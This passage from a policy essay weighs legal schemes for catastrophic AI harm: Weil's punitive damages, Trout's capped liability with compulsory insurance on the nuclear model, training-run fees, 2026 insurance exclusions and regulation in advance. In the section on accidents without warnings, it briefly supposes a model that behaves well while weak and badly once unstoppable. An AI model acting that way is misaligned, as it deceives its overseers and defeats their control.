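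Experts would disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe. In the worked example, an estimate of 1% instead of 0.01% would justify an award of $10 trillion, and an estimate of 0.0001% would justify $1 billion. Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average, because companies respond to the payment they expect.

But that reply holds only if the company can pay the high awards. Suppose half of juries would award $1 billion and the other half $199 billion, so that the average award is the correct $100 billion. A company worth $50 billion would pay either $1 billion or everything it has, an average of $25.5 billion, so the high awards would not make up for the low ones.

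The independent researcher Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could find accidents that are reliable indicators of the catastrophic risk. He also thinks companies would learn very little from such an award about what to fix, and that some might consider a strong legal team a less risky investment than safety measures.

### The constitutional ratio

Trout also objects that the scheme may violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards exceeding a single-digit ratio to compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil's awards in the drug trial are 200 times the compensation, and $100 billion for a $10 million injury is 10,000 times the compensation. At a ratio of nine to one, the victim of that injury could receive at most $90 million in punitive damages,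 less than a thousandth of the calculated amount.

The Court has allowed punitive damages to reflect harm that could have happened but didn't. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), however, it limited this to potential harm to the plaintiff, and said a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. A jury may still consider the danger to others when it decides how reprehensible the conduct was. Nearly all of the loss in a catastrophe would fall on people other than the plaintiff, so Weil's calculation depends on harm that the Court excluded.

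An ordinary statute cannot override a constitutional limit. Congress could try to avoid this limit by charging developers a fee for the risk they create, instead of letting juries award damages for it, but then it would not need to wait for an accident before charging them.

### When no small accident comes first

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that his mechanism fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce warnings. A model that helps a murderer design a pathogen might harm nobody before an attack that harms millions. A model that behaved well while it was weak, and badly only once it could no longer be stopped, would also cause no smaller accident for which a court could award punitive damages.

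A company might reduce the small accidents that serve as warnings without making catastrophe less likely. Suppose it trains its model so that the chance of a small accident falls from 1% to 0.1%, while the chance of a catastrophe stays the same. If courts adjust the award properly, it rises to $1 trillion, which nobody can pay. If they don't, the company's expected bill falls by nine-tenths although the risk of catastrophe is unchanged. Weil's fractions, which reflect how closely an injury is connected with the catastrophe, are meant to discourage this, but they can only divide up damages that someone is able to claim.

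### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance doesn't depend on a warning, because the company pays premiums before anything goes wrong. An insurer that must pay for an accident also has a reason to find out how likely it is. In Weil's version, a regulator would decide how much harm a model could do, and the developer could release it only if it could find and afford insurance for that amount. He sees this as a check on developers whom the threat of liability wouldn't deter because they don't believe in the danger.

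Trout gives a related reason in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. The developers that move fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk, so competition rewards underestimating it. A premium turns a large, uncertain future cost into a definite present one.

His model is the nuclear power industry. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must carry insurance, and the law limits what they owe for an accident. Trout would make frontier developers liable for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be:

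- strict, so that a developer could not escape by showing it had taken care;
- exclusive, so that victims could claim only from the developer and not from its customers or suppliers;
- capped, at a sum well above what the developer could pay by itself, with compulsory insurance to cover it.

Making only the developer liable reduces lawsuits and lets insurers put all their capacity behind one policy. It also means a customer who carelessly connects a model to a chemical plant owes the victims nothing. Trout thinks customers will be able to prevent less harm as models become more autonomous, which is plausible, but until then it would be better to let the developer recover some of the damages from careless customers.

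He expects insurers to act partly as regulators. There have been too few accidents to set premiums from past claims, so insurers would have to study how a model might fail, and inspect developers. Nuclear insurers already send specialised engineers into power plants. Insurers usually avoid paying for safety research that their rivals could use, but this risk is so large that they would probably have to pool their money and act together.

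The nuclear companies also police one another. Members of their mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When managers at one utility ignored the institute's warnings, it sent those warnings to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, but reactors resemble one another far more than successive AI models do, and a powerful government regulator backed the nuclear industry's self-policing.

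### Who pays above the cap

A liability cap limits what the developer owes but not the damage, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says of the nuclear cap. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce the amount of AI development without making developers more careful. With a $200 billion cap, an accident that did $1 trillion of damage would leave victims with $800 billion in losses unless the government paid.

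Whether the cap hurts the victims depends on how rich the developer is. If the developer is worth $100 billion and has no insurance, unlimited liability gives them $100 billion, and Trout's scheme gives them $200 billion. If it is worth $800 billion, the same cap costs them $600 billion, which the company keeps. Trout's principle that the cap should exceed what the developer could pay by itself would prevent this, but only if the cap rose with the company's value.

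His main argument for a cap is that premiums would otherwise be prohibitive. But an insurance policy has its own limit, so Congress could require $200 billion of cover and leave the developer's remaining assets available to the victims. The insurer's maximum payment would be the same as under a $200 billion cap on liability, and the developer would have more to lose. A cap on liability therefore needs a different defence, such as AI's benefits to people who don't pay for it. Those benefits might justify a public contribution to the losses, as they did in the discussion of subsidies, but not leaving the losses with the victims.

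For losses beyond private insurance, Trout's other paper proposes a government scheme. Every developer would pay a fee for each large training run, based on how dangerous experts thought the model would be. In the worked example, the fee would be $1 billion, equal to the expected punitive damages under Weil's scheme. But the company could afford the fee, and every company that takes the risk would pay it before any accident happened.

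The nuclear industry's fee is a poor model because operators paid the government a fixed amount for each unit of generating power, however safely they ran their plants. Trout would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. Each expert would estimate the danger and predict the others' answers, and the government would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly, provided they expect most others to do the same. A developer's answer would not count towards its own fee.

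This might well produce honest estimates in the survey, but if nobody knows whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.0001% or 1%, the fee will still be a guess. Its advantage over a jury's guess is that the same figure applies to everyone and a company knows it before training.

Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, with larger public top-ups for projects that several developers chose to support. That could prevent accidents, but it would leave less money to pay victims, so taxpayers might have to cover most of a large loss. He also notes that governments are judgment-proof against an existential catastrophe, so for that risk the scheme is a tax and provides no insurance.

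### What insurers did in 2026

In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions for generative AI. Two of the three remove cover for bodily injury and property damage. A waterworks with a policy containing either of these might have no insurance for claims from people its AI model made ill. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use the exclusions.

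Several insurers went further and introduced "absolute" exclusions, which remove cover whenever a claim involves the use or development of AI, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*, a law firm's note to clients. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most policies still did not mention AI. This leaves policyholders and insurers to argue over cover after an accident. In October the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

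These are mostly policies for ordinary businesses, so they are weak evidence of what a specialised pool of insurers might offer a frontier developer. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public is more direct evidence. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even remote dangers in these filings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, but a developer that has told investors its losses may be uninsurable can hardly assure the public that its insurance will compensate them.

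A law that requires insurance nobody sells effectively bans the activity. Weil would accept that result for a model whose worst accidents no insurer will cover. But an insurer may refuse because the danger is great, or only because it can't work out a price. A new industry pool, with the government covering losses above a certain level, would help distinguish these cases.

### Reasons not to look

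All these schemes depend on knowing how dangerous a model is, and much of that knowledge has to come from its developer. Ramakrishnan warns that liability gives the developer a reason not to acquire it. A test that reveals a danger can help victims prove that the model injured them. It can also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators can order them to test their products. Nobody has comparable power over frontier developers in the United States.

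Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that a company was careless to be compensated, but they still have to prove that its model caused the harm. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep records that link the model to a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights instead, the victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give companies a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. A jury can hold that choice against the company under negligence, but under strict liability it makes no difference once the victims have proved causation.

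Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite research on nuclear operators, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of how a company manages its risks can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Such records help a company whose tests went well or that acted on bad results, but hurt one that found a danger and released the model anyway. A company cannot know before it runs a test which of these positions it will be in.

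Under Weil's punitive damages, a company could owe far more because of a risk estimate it wrote down. If outside experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% and the company's own safety team writes a memo that puts it at 1%, the memo could multiply the award by a hundred. The jury may also consider what the company should have known, but that is much harder to prove than what somebody wrote down.

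Ramakrishnan suggests laws under which a developer could owe a winning victim extra damages if it had failed to look for harm, disclose it, or hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, executives could be personally liable if the company had not hired such evaluators or had not used a precaution that a comparable rival used. Personal liability means that executives can lose more than their shares when the company fails. But he doubts that these measures would outweigh the incentive to stay ignorant, and they take effect only after somebody is hurt.

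### Rules made in advance

Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before harm occurs, and must give government officials or independent experts the power to check that they do. In 2024 he had argued that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool. He changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities were now emerging.

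His article of the same year with van der Merwe and colleagues had already preferred regulation to liability if a country could have only one. Tort cases can take years or decades to reach judgment, and most settle without creating new law. The authors still wanted both. Companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency, and a court can demand more care than outdated rules require.

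Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that regulation requires agreement about the danger. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI is an imminent threat to humanity or an ordinary technology, so legislators are likely to pass rules that are far too weak or far too strict. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because developers will pay little if the danger is small and a lot if it is large. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which know most about them. On the podcast, he said that if a developer thinks releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, he would want it to wait six months for better tools. He did not want to rely entirely on the government to specify how to make a model safe.

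This is a good argument about accidents that courts can compensate. It is much weaker for the catastrophes that punitive damages are supposed to cover, because someone then has to estimate the risk in advance, and disagreement among experts makes that hard. Weil answers that regulators have the harder job, since they must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it. That is true of some rules, but a government can require a developer to test its models, keep records, report accidents and admit outside evaluators without knowing either. These are the rules Ramakrishnan wants most urgently, and they would also give juries and insurers better evidence.

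The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Weil accepts some regulation, and mainly insists that following the rules should not protect a company from being sued. He also lists the limits of liability. It doesn't fund safety research that every company could use for free. It can't easily deal with harm that has no identifiable victim or cause, such as damage to elections, or with a developer that publishes a discovery and so makes its rivals race harder. A foreign developer may have no assets that a court can seize, though a treaty could help. Governments are often immune from suits, and officials care more about votes than about damages.

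I think Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about harm too large to pay for. The two schemes that might make liability work for such harm, a fee for each training run and insurance coverage set by a regulator, are themselves forms of regulation in advance.

### Which scheme suits which reason

Different moral reasons for strict liability favour different schemes. Honoré's theory supports strict liability without a cap, since the harm is the developer's doing however large it is. The theory does not support punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen, because there is no outcome for the developer to be responsible for. But it supports a duty to disclose, because a company owes its victims an acknowledgement and an explanation, and it cannot give them if it has avoided finding out what its model did.

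Compulsory insurance fits Keating's argument best, because the premium spreads the cost among the developer's customers and investors, and the victims receive the money. For losses above the insured amount, a public fund would fit the argument better than a cap on liability, particularly if developers' fees paid for most of it. Taxpayers who benefit from AI without paying for it can fairly contribute the rest.

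Insurance also fits Fletcher's account, as long as it pays victims in full. A farmer in a country without AI developers has the same claim as the developer's neighbours, and an American fund that paid only Americans would leave his claim unpaid. When nobody can pay, a rule that stops a dangerous release is best for the farmer.

The economic argument doesn't require that victims receive anything. By that argument, a fee for each training run is better than Weil's punitive damages, because the company can pay the fee and owes it even if the run happens to cause no harm.

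The argument from keeping a tiger supports strict liability for accidents that happen despite every effort at control. It also supports a legal duty to monitor AI models and switch them off, since developers can often do both.

Conditional permission requires proof in advance that the company can repair the harm. An insurance policy can provide that proof up to its limit, as a blaster's policy does. No policy can provide it for a risk of extinction, so imposing that risk needs some other justification. A regulator can demand that justification before the model is trained, whereas a court has to wait for a claim.
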